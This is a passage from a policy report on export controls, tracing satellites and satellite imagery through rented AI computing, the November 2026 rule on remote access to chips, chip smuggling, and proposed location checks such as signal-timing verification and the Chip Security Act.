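That recovery is Hoffner's strongest evidence. The American share of manufacturing revenue was returning to its earlier level by 2009 and reached 69 per cent in 2013, while satellites were still on the Munitions List. But these figures include government satellites, and the Pentagon buys from American firms, so the share can rise because of American military spending rather than more sales to foreign customers.

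The law probably caused a smaller part of the decline than its critics claimed. Its effects are clearest where a foreign buyer could easily choose another supplier or wanted to launch in China. The reported losses of small component makers are more credible than the headline figures, because several surveys and the firms' compliance costs support them.

### Fifteen years on the list

The law's drawbacks were clear early, but reform was slow because officials could not change the law without Congress. A bill in 2000 would have returned communications satellites to Commerce Department control, and another in 2001 would have done so with more review by other agencies. Both failed, as did a narrower 2004 proposal to let firms give marketing information to NATO allies and a few other countries without a licence.

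The statute also made the wrong precautions mandatory. Defense Department monitors had to attend low-risk activities, such as taking a satellite to a foreign launch site, and the exporter had to pay for the monitoring. The law even required security for the special table that had held a satellite in Russia, after workers had attached the satellite to its rocket. But it did not require monitoring when American and Russian engineers discussed changes to a Russian rocket engine. The Pentagon could monitor such talks only at its own expense.

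In 2009 the Obama administration began a review of all export controls, and Congress asked the Defense and State departments to assess the risk of taking satellites off the Munitions List. In their 2012 report the departments found that foreign suppliers offered equivalents of many controlled items. They concluded that the strict rules put American manufacturers at a disadvantage and brought "no noticeable benefit to national security". They still favored some controls, because even an ordinary satellite could give a country with little experience in space its first military communications or a means of jamming. They considered engineers' advice even more dangerous, so they wanted to keep help with foreign launches on the Munitions List.

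Congress returned authority over satellites to the president in a defence act signed in January 2013. The act required officials to keep refusing exports to China, North Korea and state sponsors of terrorism. Hoffner argues that this condition made the reform politically possible, and that shrinking military budgets had made commercial sales more important to the industry. In 1996, by contrast, satellites removed from the Munitions List were also no longer subject to the arms embargo on China.

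### The new list

Defense Department reviewers then sorted the old category using two tests. They kept an item on the Munitions List if it was inherently military, or if it gave the United States a critical military or intelligence advantage and was available almost exclusively from American suppliers. The second test matters most for parts makers because its result depends partly on foreign competition.

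Commercial communications satellites, less capable imaging satellites and hundreds of thousands of individual parts moved to the Commerce list. Sixteen critical technologies, along with spy satellites and weapons, stayed on the original list. The sale of satellite images has its own licensing system.

A new definition of "specially designed" replaced the old catch-all for parts. It first covers any part made for use in a controlled item, then releases parts that meet certain conditions, for example if the same part is in production for an uncontrolled product, or if the maker developed it for general use. It releases bolts, screws, washers, springs and similar items outright, whatever their shape, so the longer bolt for the French panel no longer needs a licence.

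A solar cell designed for a satellite usually remains controlled, but under easier conditions. Its maker pays no fee and can apply for a licence without a signed purchase order. The licence normally lasts four years. Many parts can go to 36 friendly countries under a licence exception. A European company can re-export a satellite without American permission if controlled American content makes up less than 25 per cent of its value.

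This allowance does not apply to countries under an American arms embargo. If a European satellite contains even one American connector designed for satellites, its maker needs a licence to send it to China, and officials will refuse. So a manufacturer that hopes to sell to China or launch there still has reason to avoid American parts.

### After the reform

Writing in 2020, Hoffner saw no significant effect on the market and attributed this to the continuing bar on China. Later comparisons are harder because in 2019 SpaceX began launching thousands of its own Starlink satellites, which count as American production but have little to do with foreign buyers' choices. The clearest gains are in paperwork, since 13 of the 20 countries where American space firms had the most customers qualified for the new licence exception.

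China's space industry kept advancing without American satellites, and its Long March rockets are now among the world's most successful, as Lewis points out. But the embargo did deprive China of launch business like Iridium's, which used Chinese rockets for seven of its 21 launches between 1997 and 1999, and of the contact with Western engineers that came with it. This part of the policy addressed the original breach, and the government could have kept it without requiring licences to export bolts to France.

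The State Department's catch-all grew automatically, because each new satellite design brought newly modified parts. CoCom's lists also tended to grow, but officials had to add each item. Automatic growth does little harm unless foreign firms also make the parts, in which case every buyer has a reason to switch to those firms. The smallest suppliers have the least money to spend on compliance.

Congress put satellites on the Munitions List by statute because it did not trust the executive to resist exporters, and the statute kept them there through three presidencies. In 2013 Congress kept in statute only the rules for the countries that worried it most and let officials revise the technical list. Officials have since done so without new legislation, and in 2017 they raised the telescope size that puts an imaging satellite on the Munitions List from 0.35 to 0.5 metres. In October 2024 the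 Commerce Department removed licence requirements for some spacecraft and parts going to more than 40 friendly countries, and for the least sensitive parts going to most of the world.

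## Controlling a service: satellite images and rented computing

A government that wants to photograph its neighbour's airfields can buy a satellite or buy the photographs. If it buys a satellite, it chooses the targets itself, and the seller usually learns nothing about them. If it buys photographs, it has to tell a company which place to photograph in each order, and the company can refuse the order or close the account. AI developers can similarly buy chips or rent time on chips that someone else owns and runs.

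Renting is easier to police than selling. The operator keeps the machine, so the customer cannot resell it, and the operator can cut off a customer who turns out to be dangerous. Nobody could cut off the Leningrad shipyard once it had its milling machines. But the operator cannot take back a satellite image, or an AI model trained on rented chips, once the customer has downloaded it, because the customer can make copies.

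### Licences to photograph the Earth

Under a 1992 law, a private American firm needs a Commerce Department licence to operate an imaging satellite. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) handles the applications. This licence is separate from the export licence the firm would need to sell a satellite abroad.

Foreign competition was one reason for the law. France had sold satellite images since 1986, and Russia began to sell sharper ones from its military satellites in the early 1990s. In 1992 the United Arab Emirates asked to buy a complete spy satellite from an American company. In March 1994 President Clinton set a policy that let American firms sell detailed images around the world under licence, while officials would consider sales of whole satellites case by case.

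James Lewis, writing for CEPA, argues that selling images left the United States with more control than selling satellites would have. That control came through licences, which for years required the firm to keep control of the satellite from American soil, to be able to override commands from any ground station abroad, and to keep records of what the satellite photographed. But this did not stop determined customers from getting their own satellites. In 2013 the Emirates ordered two from French companies.

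### Resolution limits

These licences mainly limited resolution, the width of ground that each pixel covers. At a resolution of ten metres, an analyst can recognise an airport; at one metre, count the aircraft; and at 30 centimetres, often tell what type they are.

Officials relaxed the limit in steps. A 1994 licence allowed one-metre images, and Ikonos, the satellite that took them, went into orbit in 1999. From late 2000 NOAA licensed half-metre images, but firms had to wait 24 hours before releasing the sharpest. GeoEye-1, launched in 2008, could photograph details as small as 41 centimetres, but its owner had to blur the images to 50 centimetres for everyone except the US government and its approved partners. In June 2014 the department agreed to let DigitalGlobe sell images as sharp as 25 centimetres.

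In 1996 Congress barred American firms from selling images of Israel more detailed than those that foreign companies sold. NOAA interpreted this as a limit of two metres. By 2012 a French satellite was supplying half-metre images, yet NOAA kept the two-metre limit until July 2020, when it changed the figure to 40 centimetres. Although the law tied the limit to foreign competition, the limit did not change until officials updated their view of what competitors sold.

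### Shutter control

The licences also let the government order a firm to stop photographing an area, or to withhold the images, when national security or foreign policy required it. News organisations objected that this power, commonly called shutter control, would restrain the press before publication, much as Daniel Bernstein objected to licences for encryption code.

No court ruled on that objection, because the government never publicly used the power in the quarter-century before the 2020 rules. It came closest in October 2001, when the United States began bombing Afghanistan. The Pentagon's mapping agency bought exclusive rights to Ikonos's images of the country for about $1.9 million a month, rather than ordering the satellite's owner to stop selling them. The deal lasted about two months and kept the images from other customers, as an order would have, but gave the company no reason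 to sue.

An operator can also cut off one customer without affecting the others. In March 2025 the Trump administration suspended Ukraine's access to a website that distributes images the US government buys from the American company Maxar. It restored access within days, after talks between the two governments. A seller of satellites cannot apply such quick, reversible pressure. The suspension also gave other governments a reason to buy their own satellites.

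### Limits tied to foreign competition

The Commerce Department rewrote the licensing rules in May 2020. Companies had objected to its 2019 draft, which would have sorted satellites by the risk they posed. Under the final rules, the department compares each system with what is already on the market.

| Tier | Images the satellite can take | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Much the same as foreign firms already sell | The minimum that the law requires |
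| 2 | Much the same as only other American firms sell | The minimum, plus obedience to shutter-control orders |
| 3 | Better than anyone sells | As for Tier 2, plus temporary conditions written for that system, normally for up to three years |

A satellite therefore moves to a more lightly regulated tier as competitors catch up. The government gives up its shutter-control power over Tier 1, but such an order would achieve little because customers could get similar images from foreign firms. Temporary conditions on Tier 3 lapse unless officials extend them, whereas the limit on images of Israel stayed in place until officials changed it. In August 2023 the department removed 39 conditions from Tier 3 licences.

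Lewis argues that caution in the earlier years lost markets to foreign firms. His strongest example is radar satellites, which can see through cloud and at night. German and Italian satellites were supplying one-metre radar images from about 2007, while American firms did not sell radar images from their own satellites until about 2020. Licensing was only part of the cause, since one American company received a radar licence in 1998 and never launched. The losses in satellite images are also easier to accept than those in satellite parts, because American firms sold the sharpest optical images on the market for much of this period.

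### Renting chips that one may not buy

Until November 2026, American export rules treated rented computing far more leniently than satellite images. The Bureau of Industry and Security left rented computing capacity outside the rules in opinions of 2009 and 2014, which also covered remote use of software, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

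Those opinions became important after the chip controls began. Since 2023 a firm headquartered in China has needed a licence to acquire advanced chips anywhere outside the United States, even through a foreign subsidiary. Quartz (2026) reports that the bureau reminded exporters of this in May 2026. But a Malaysian company could buy the same chips and rent them to the same Chinese firm. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had "unfettered access" to chips abroad through cloud companies, according to *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (2025) by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip industry. SemiAnalysis counted about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity under construction in Malaysia alone, as much as Meta had used worldwide to serve its traffic at the start of 2024.

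Many politicians describe this as a loophole, but Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a personal newsletter, argues that most of it was a system the US government chose for good reasons. Lewis's case for selling images partly supports this view, since a chip in Malaysia stays with an operator that depends on American suppliers. But the conditions differed, because an American imaging firm had to keep records and obey orders to stop, while the bureau had told computing firms that their service needed no licence.

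The January 2026 policy on H200 chips for China requires the exporter to confirm that no barred user will get access to them, even remotely or after the sale, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Much of the checking falls to the Chinese buyer, which American officials cannot easily inspect.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in its last week, the Biden administration had issued a broader rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, which also contained the short-lived control on model weights. It sorted countries into three tiers and would have limited how much computing power each country and operator could accumulate.

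| Destination or buyer | Limit | Equivalent in H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 18 close partners, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan | No cap, subject to security conditions | No cap |
| Each other country not under an arms embargo | 790 million TPP in total for 2025–27 | 50,000 |
| Small orders in those countries | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year, outside the country's total | 1,700 |
| A trusted operator approved for one of those countries | 5,064 million TPP by the end of 2027 | 320,000 |
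| A trusted operator based in the United States or a partner country | At most 7 per cent of its computing power in any one of those countries and 25 per cent in all of them | Depends on the operator's size |
| China and other countries under an arms embargo | Licence, with refusal presumed | None expected |

Operators earned trusted status by meeting standards for security and customer screening, so the rule favoured companies that officials could hold to account. American operators also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. A country could double its allocation by signing an agreement with the United States.

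The caps would have been tight for the countries with the largest plans. Including servers and cooling, 50,000 H100s need roughly 70 megawatts, about 2 per cent of the capacity SemiAnalysis counted under construction in Malaysia. Nearly all the remaining capacity there would have depended on trusted operators.

CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warns that the caps could create the rival, China-led AI supply chain they were meant to prevent. Defenders of the caps replied that few countries would notice them, because most of the world's AI data centres were already in the United States and its partners. CSIS answers that this greatly understates the harm to countries such as Malaysia, India and the Emirates, which had planned on getting more chips. The warning is plausible but untested, because the caps never applied. Buyers who turned to China would also have had to find a Chinese supplier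 with chips to spare.

Companies and allied governments protested, and the Trump administration dropped the rule two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect, saying the tiers would have damaged relations with dozens of countries. The replacement it promised took 18 months.

### The trigger of 12 million

The replacement rule was issued on 16 November 2026 and took effect three days later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The government put the rule into force before taking comments, which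 it will accept until 19 January 2027. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) notes that agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies.

The main clause controls a service through the goods that provide it. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that gives certain customers more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power in total. Those customers are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers indirect access, so an operator cannot avoid it by renting through a middleman. Officials decide each application on its merits, without a presumption of refusal.

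TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on, and an H100 scores about 15,800. The trigger in H100s is therefore:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

That is 95 standard servers of eight chips each. The number is the same for the H200, which has the same score. A customer could rent more than 5,000 of the weaker H20s before reaching the threshold, but only about 300 of Nvidia's B200s, which came out in 2024. Nvidia sells similar chips in racks of 72, and a fifth rack would exceed the threshold.

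The trigger is low by the standards of AI training. The cluster used to train DeepSeek's V3 model was about 2.7 times the trigger, since its H800s calculate as fast as H100s. Running nonstop at full theoretical speed, 760 H100s would need more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the Diffusion Rule controlled model weights. The trigger also covers firms that only run finished models for large numbers of users, which the bureau gives as one of its aims because models can support military and intelligence work after training too.

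TPP measures computing capacity, not the amount of calculation done. A customer that rents 2,000 H100s for a month needs a licence, while one that rents 700 for three years stays below the licensing threshold, even though it gets about 12 times as much calculation. A capacity threshold makes sense if the danger is a very large model trained quickly, but less sense if the danger is a steady supply of smaller models.

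### Linked sites and later tenants

The rule also counts computing power across linked data centres, to stop operators from staying below the limit by splitting a customer's chips between buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Two halls in Johor that run as one cloud, for example, count together. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the computing power that serves Chinese customers separate from the rest.

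The count appears to include only chips within a single linked group. If so, a Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected companies without any of the companies needing a licence. The developer could not easily train one large model that way, because data would move too slowly between the companies' chips, but it could run finished models or many small experiments.

The rule also applies when an operator changes customers. Suppose a Malaysian company runs 2,000 H100s for a Japanese client, the client leaves, and ByteDance offers to take its place. The Malaysian company would need a licence before it accepted, even if it bought the chips second-hand and has never dealt with an American firm. American law can cover this deal because it defines an in-country transfer to include a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country, even if the item does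 not move.

Building the chips into a foreign product does not avoid the rule either. The rule has no allowance for small amounts of American content like the one for European satellites, so a single covered chip is enough to bring a foreign-made server under it.

### Existing contracts and five more countries

Operators that were already serving Chinese customers above the trigger have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". At the bureau's average pace in 2025, an operator that waits until January to apply has little chance of an answer before the deadline.

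A second control depends on where chips are going. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the government sees an unusually high risk of diversion after a series of smuggling cases. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Companies based in the United States are exempt if the government receives monthly reports on the shipments. The exemption covers only this control, so an American cloud company that meets the reporting condition can stock a data centre in Johor without a licence, but it still needs one if it knows that the site will rent a thousand H100s to ByteDance.

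The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the American control system. A separate clause gives chip designers in the affected countries fewer ways to show that chips they order from contract factories fall outside the controls. Although the bureau formally scrapped the Diffusion Rule, it kept the part that leaves chips made abroad with American technology under American jurisdiction wherever they go.

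### What the rule costs

The first effects went well beyond Chinese tenants. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article, relays reports that Nvidia asked the firms that build its AI servers to stop sending them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and that Dell and Supermicro warned customers there not to expect servers they had already ordered. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks had put related loans on hold. SemiAnalysis estimates that companies delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of cloud business, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

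That total combines delays with cancellations less than three weeks after the rule took effect, so some of the business may return once officials issue licences. It also includes both intended and unintended losses. The rule is meant to cut off Chinese developers' access to rented chips, but uncertainty also keeps harmless customers, such as a Thai hospital or bank, from getting servers. The rule did not require those losses, since the exporter could have applied for a licence. Satellite parts makers lost sales to the same kind of uncertainty after 1999.

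Patel and colleagues wrote in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (2026), days before the rule appeared, that they supported some restrictions but that poorly designed ones would damage American interests. By contrast, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, calls the rule an important step that will help protect America's lead in AI (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to adapt by training their models at home and running them on chips abroad. If it is right, the rule would push the most demanding work onto China's scarcer chips, but running a popular model on more than 760 H100s abroad would still need a licence.

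### Whether the government has the power

The legal dispute begins with the bureau's opinions of 2009 and 2014, which said that renting out computing power needed no licence. Operators signed contracts with Chinese customers while that was the bureau's published view. Morrison Foerster calls the new rule's assertions about the legal status of these past deployments "contestable". A company that relied on official advice has a fair complaint if the government now treats its old contracts as suspect.

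The House has passed a bill that would give the bureau authority over remote access, so opponents can ask why the bureau needs a bill if it already has that authority. The government's best answer is that the rule licenses chips, which the bureau has long controlled, rather than the rental itself. The government calls the new control "a logical extension" of the licence that Chinese-owned companies already need to acquire the same chips. Wiley's lawyers read the rule as narrowing the old opinions without completely overturning them.

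Controlling rented computing through chip exports leaves a gap, because a chip that never leaves the United States needs no export licence. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Washington could most easily watch the customers it finds hardest to reach in Malaysia if they used data centres in the United States, but it would need a tool other than an export licence.

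### Recommenders or language models

The exemption for commercial recommender systems is the hardest clause to apply. These systems predict what a person will click on or buy next, and choose which videos to show on TikTok or which products to show on a shopping site. The government exempted them because it does not think they pose the same threat to national security. Without the exemption, Chinese retailers and social media companies would need licences for some of the most ordinary uses of rented chips.

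An imaging company knows the coordinates of every picture it sells, but a computing company normally cannot read a customer's code or data, and customers would not accept it if it could. The computing company therefore has to infer what a customer is doing from how many chips the customer rents, how much power those chips draw and how much data they exchange.

A cloud provider can sometimes tell whether a customer is training a large language model or running a recommender system. Training a large language model keeps thousands of chips working in step for weeks, with heavy traffic between them and a nearly constant power draw. The load from serving recommendations follows user activity, rising in the evening and falling at night. But companies also train their recommenders, often repeatedly on fresh data, and some newer ones use the same basic design as language models, so the two kinds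 of training can look alike in power and network data. Knowing the customer does not settle the question either, because ByteDance runs one of the world's largest recommenders and also develops language models.

The rule applies to an operator with "knowledge", which in American export law does not require certainty. It includes being aware of a high probability, and it covers people who deliberately avoid finding out. An operator can write the permitted use into the contract, reserve a right to audit, and investigate when the load does not match what the customer described. It could also rent out chips with slow connections between them, which would be good enough for serving recommendations but awkward for training a large model. However, the bureau dropped its own limit on connection speed in 2023 after finding that chips with slower connections could do nearly as well.

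These measures would catch careless customers more often than determined ones. If a company trained a recommendation system by day and a language model by night, on the same chips under the same contract, its cloud provider would have little evidence of the language model. Better evidence may come later from the company itself, if it publishes a model that needed more computing power than the company is known to have at home.

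## Checks after sale: machine tools, computers and AI chips

An export licence records a good's expected recipient and location when officials approve the sale. The good may last ten years, during which its owner can sell it, lease it, ship it to a branch abroad or go bankrupt. Licensing officials learn of this only if someone tells them. Many of these moves require new permission, but a dealer who intends to break the rules won't apply for it.

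After a sale, governments and manufacturers can check on a good by visiting the buyer, keeping a record of each unit, or putting a device inside the good that reports or reacts when something changes. An inspector sees the actual machine, but only on the day of the visit. A register covers every unit all year, but a false entry looks like a true one. A device works without an inspector, but it measures only one or two things, and the good's owner has years to tamper with it.

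### Visits to exported computers

The 1997 American law that required exporters of fast computers to give notice of their sales also required the Commerce Department to check each computer above 2,000 MTOPS that reached a Tier 3 country such as China, India or Russia. An official went to see the computer and confirmed that the buyer named on the paperwork had it.

GAO examined these visits in 1998 and found them of little use. They showed where a computer was but not how its owner used it. The visiting officials had no special training in computers, so a buyer could easily hide a forbidden use. Detecting such use would have required experts to analyse the machine's internal data, which GAO considered costly and intrusive. Between visits, the government relied mainly on exporters to monitor their own customers.

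China had not allowed such visits. In June 1998 it agreed to accept some, but its trade ministry kept control over each one. American officials therefore had the least access in the country that worried them most. The requirement also covered a growing number of ordinary business servers, because these were passing 2,000 MTOPS by the end of the decade.

In January 2004 GAO reported that the Commerce Department had approved 7,680 licences for dual-use goods of all kinds to countries of concern between fiscal 2000 and 2002, and had completed visits for 428 of them, about one in eighteen. Inspectors often did not check the licence conditions, and some buyers did not know them. Even a small chance of a visit can deter a buyer if a bad result ends the supply, but GAO found that bad results had only a limited effect on later applications.

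### Machine tools that lock when moved

Several Japanese machine tool makers, among them DMG Mori, Mazak and Okuma, fit relocation detectors to their machines. Moving a machine of several tonnes requires unbolting and lifting it, and the detector registers the movement. When the owner next switches the machine on, it will not cut until the maker unlocks it. The owner has to contact the maker, which first checks the new address and user.

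No international agreement requires the device. Pressure to install it comes from national licensing offices, above all Japan's, which view sales of controlled machines more favorably if the machines have it, and from makers who remember the damage done by the Toshiba–Kongsberg affair. Makers do not publish how often the lock triggers, fails or is defeated by tampering, so outsiders must rely largely on the makers' own descriptions.

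The lock detects only movement, so it does nothing about a machine that goes straight to a front company and stays there, or one that makes both car parts and missile parts. It would not have stopped the Leningrad shipyard from using its mills, because the makers' own technicians helped to install them. A skilled workshop might also replace the machine's electronics, though it would lose the maker's support and probably some accuracy.

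The lock rarely inconveniences honest owners, because most of them move a machine once or twice in its life. Data centre operators move servers between racks and buildings all the time, so a motion lock on a chip would trigger constantly. Officials want to know which country a chip is in.

### How many AI chips leak

In the best-known estimate, published in 2025, researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a middle figure of 140,000. The range is wide because the researchers relied on patchy reports of individual deals and sellers. If all the chips were in the class of Nvidia's H100, 140,000 would be enough for about 68 clusters of the size that DeepSeek reported using for its V3 model.

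The value of reported sales gives a rough cross-check. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. At about half a million dollars for an eight-chip server, $1 billion would buy about 2,000 servers, or 16,000 chips. That pace would give 64,000 chips a year, which is within the think tank's range but below its middle. The newspaper counted only the sales it could document, so the true figure was probably higher.

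Prosecutions provide similar evidence. The $2.5 billion of servers in the American case of March 2026 would hold about 40,000 chips at the same price, and prosecutors alleged that the defendants set out dummy servers for inspectors to count. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, in which workers put false labels on the goods. The same day, President Trump said China could buy H200s for a fee. In Singapore, prosecutors charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers worth about $390 million, which had gone on to Malaysia.

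In all of these cases, the first buyer looked like an ordinary customer in a permitted country. A licence officer would have seen nothing wrong in the application, and a visitor to the warehouse might have seen rows of servers.

### Megaspeed and the Senate hearing

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, split from a Chinese gaming company in 2023. By the autumn of 2025 it had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's chips, according to The New York Times. American officials began to examine whether some of those chips had gone to China. Nvidia said its own inquiry had found no reason to think they had. Whether Chinese customers used the chips is a separate question, because chips that never left Malaysia or Indonesia could still have served them over the internet. Such remote use was lawful until November 2026.

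On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" but said Nvidia had complied with export controls, according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he had never acknowledged the smuggling before. *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, quotes his earlier claim that there was "no evidence" of diversion. At the hearing he blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

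Senators also asked about Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. He disputes that she is a Chinese asset, and Newsweek reported that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or Nvidia. His admission matters because Nvidia and its critics now agree that the smuggling happens, though they disagree about its scale and about who should have noticed it.

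In his opening statement, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott named three routes around the controls: smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Checks on a chip's location can help against the first two. They don't address remote access, because renting a chip in Johor to someone elsewhere doesn't change its location.

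Few American officials are available to check goods in person abroad. In 2024 BIS had about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad, and one of them, in Singapore, covered all of South-East Asia and Australia. Agents on short trips and embassy staff do some of the checks, but the 1,840 checks in fiscal 2025 were spread across every kind of controlled good. An officer visiting one data centre each working day would need help to count the servers.

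### Locating a chip by timing a signal

Timed signals could replace some of this travel. A trusted computer at a known address, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the answer back, and the server measures how long this took. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance. Because no signal outruns light, the delay sets a limit on the chip's distance:

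distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a server in Singapore sends a request to a chip in Johor and gets an answer 4 milliseconds later. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the chip is at most 300 × 4 ÷ 2 = 600 kilometres away. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, and an answer from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. The chip was therefore not in mainland China when it answered. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so the chip was probably within 400 kilometres, but a cautious checker would use 600.

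If the answer takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 4,500 kilometres away, a range that includes both Shanghai and Johor. Cables take detours and equipment adds delay, so the chip may be in China or it may be nearby on a congested network. A slow answer therefore doesn't show whether the chip is in China, although a fast enough one can rule that out.

Relaying the question through a computer near the server does not help a smuggler, because the detour only delays the answer. The method depends on the chip being connected and on the key staying inside it, since anyone who extracted the key could answer from anywhere. A fast answer shows only that the chip is nearby, not who is using it or for what. GAO found that visits to computers could not show those things either.

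Distance from China matters too. Taipei is only about 250 kilometres from Fuzhou, on the Chinese coast, so a server in Taipei would need to receive a chip's reply within 1.7 milliseconds to rule out that the chip is in Fuzhou. If the chip takes one millisecond to produce its signature, little time is left for the signal to travel. Countries close to China therefore need several landmark servers near their data centres, while one or two would be enough for Brazil.

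In 2025 Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and former physicist, and independent experts said much of the technology this requires was already in Nvidia's chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites two sources who said Alphabet used something similar to track its own AI chips in its data centres. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, says developers have demonstrated the timing method on H100s. But *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists verifying chip location among the field's unsolved problems. Both views can be right, because Alphabet is locating chips that it owns and controls, owners cooperate in demonstrations, and nobody has publicly tested the method for long against owners who want to defeat it.

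### What Nvidia can already do

Nvidia told reporters in 2025 that it could not track its products after sale, according to ActuIA's *Foster Bill*. That December it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the tool could indicate which country a chip is in. Nvidia confirmed this but would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling. Customers run the tool themselves, for their own benefit, and it will not catch those who leave it off.

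In the same article, Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do what his bill required, and recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster's account is hearsay from a sponsor of the bill, but Nvidia's own tool makes it easier to believe.

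### Which mechanisms need new chips

Location is one of many things a chip or its surroundings might report. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 proposed mechanisms as deployable now, near-term, needing research or speculative. The table gives his ratings for the five that monitor how people use computing power.

| Mechanism | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
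| Cloud companies' billing and hardware records | Deployable now | Misses privately owned chips and customers who use several companies |
| Software that recognises AI training from power use, network traffic and chip activity | Deployable now with a cooperative operator; near-term otherwise | Nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate disguise |
| Identity checks on customers | Near-term | A refused customer can go to another provider |
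| Metering a building's electricity | Deployable now for rough detection | Cannot tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation |
| Counting calculations inside the chip | Needs research | No working prototype that resists tampering |

The first four checks work with existing chips. In cooperative tests, software recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. Recognising training would not settle the hardest question under the November 2026 rule on rented chips, because a company training a recommender system is also training AI.

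Chips such as the H100 already count their own calculations to help engineers find faults. Ansari considers these counters the weakest option against a hostile owner, because they are accessible through the chip's firmware, its built-in control software. Stronger designs add new circuits. One would scatter about 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each using up a computing allowance that only a new licence could renew. At 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would take up about half a per cent of the H100's 80 billion. Another design would put a separate guard processor in a sealed case between the chip and the outside world. This processor would be easier to protect, but nobody has yet worked out how much it would slow the chip.

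Ansari cites an estimate that such designs need 18 months to four years of development, then four more years to spread widely enough to matter. By that estimate they are five and a half to eight years away, and chips sold in the meantime will not have them. He also argues for a modest standard of security, under which a seal only has to show when someone has broken it. That is enough to bring an inspector, as in nuclear inspections, even if a well-equipped state could break any seal.

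### The Chip Security Act

Foster's first proposal, in 2025, would also have stopped unlicensed chips from starting up. The bill that Congress has been considering since May 2025 leaves that out. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. In June 2026 Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, proposed adding it to the annual defence bill.

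Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on every advanced data-centre chip that goes abroad. The mechanism has to make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a country under an American arms embargo. The text lists several that would qualify:

- regular audits or inventories at the buyer's site
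- regular statements from an American-run or otherwise trusted operator that it can account for all its chips
- timed signals to a landmark server
- any other method that officials judge good enough

Officials could choose different methods for different regions and companies. They could also keep a register of every exported chip with its location and current user, and require anyone in the supply chain to provide the information. They would have to study stronger methods within two years, and could then require those methods up to two years later.

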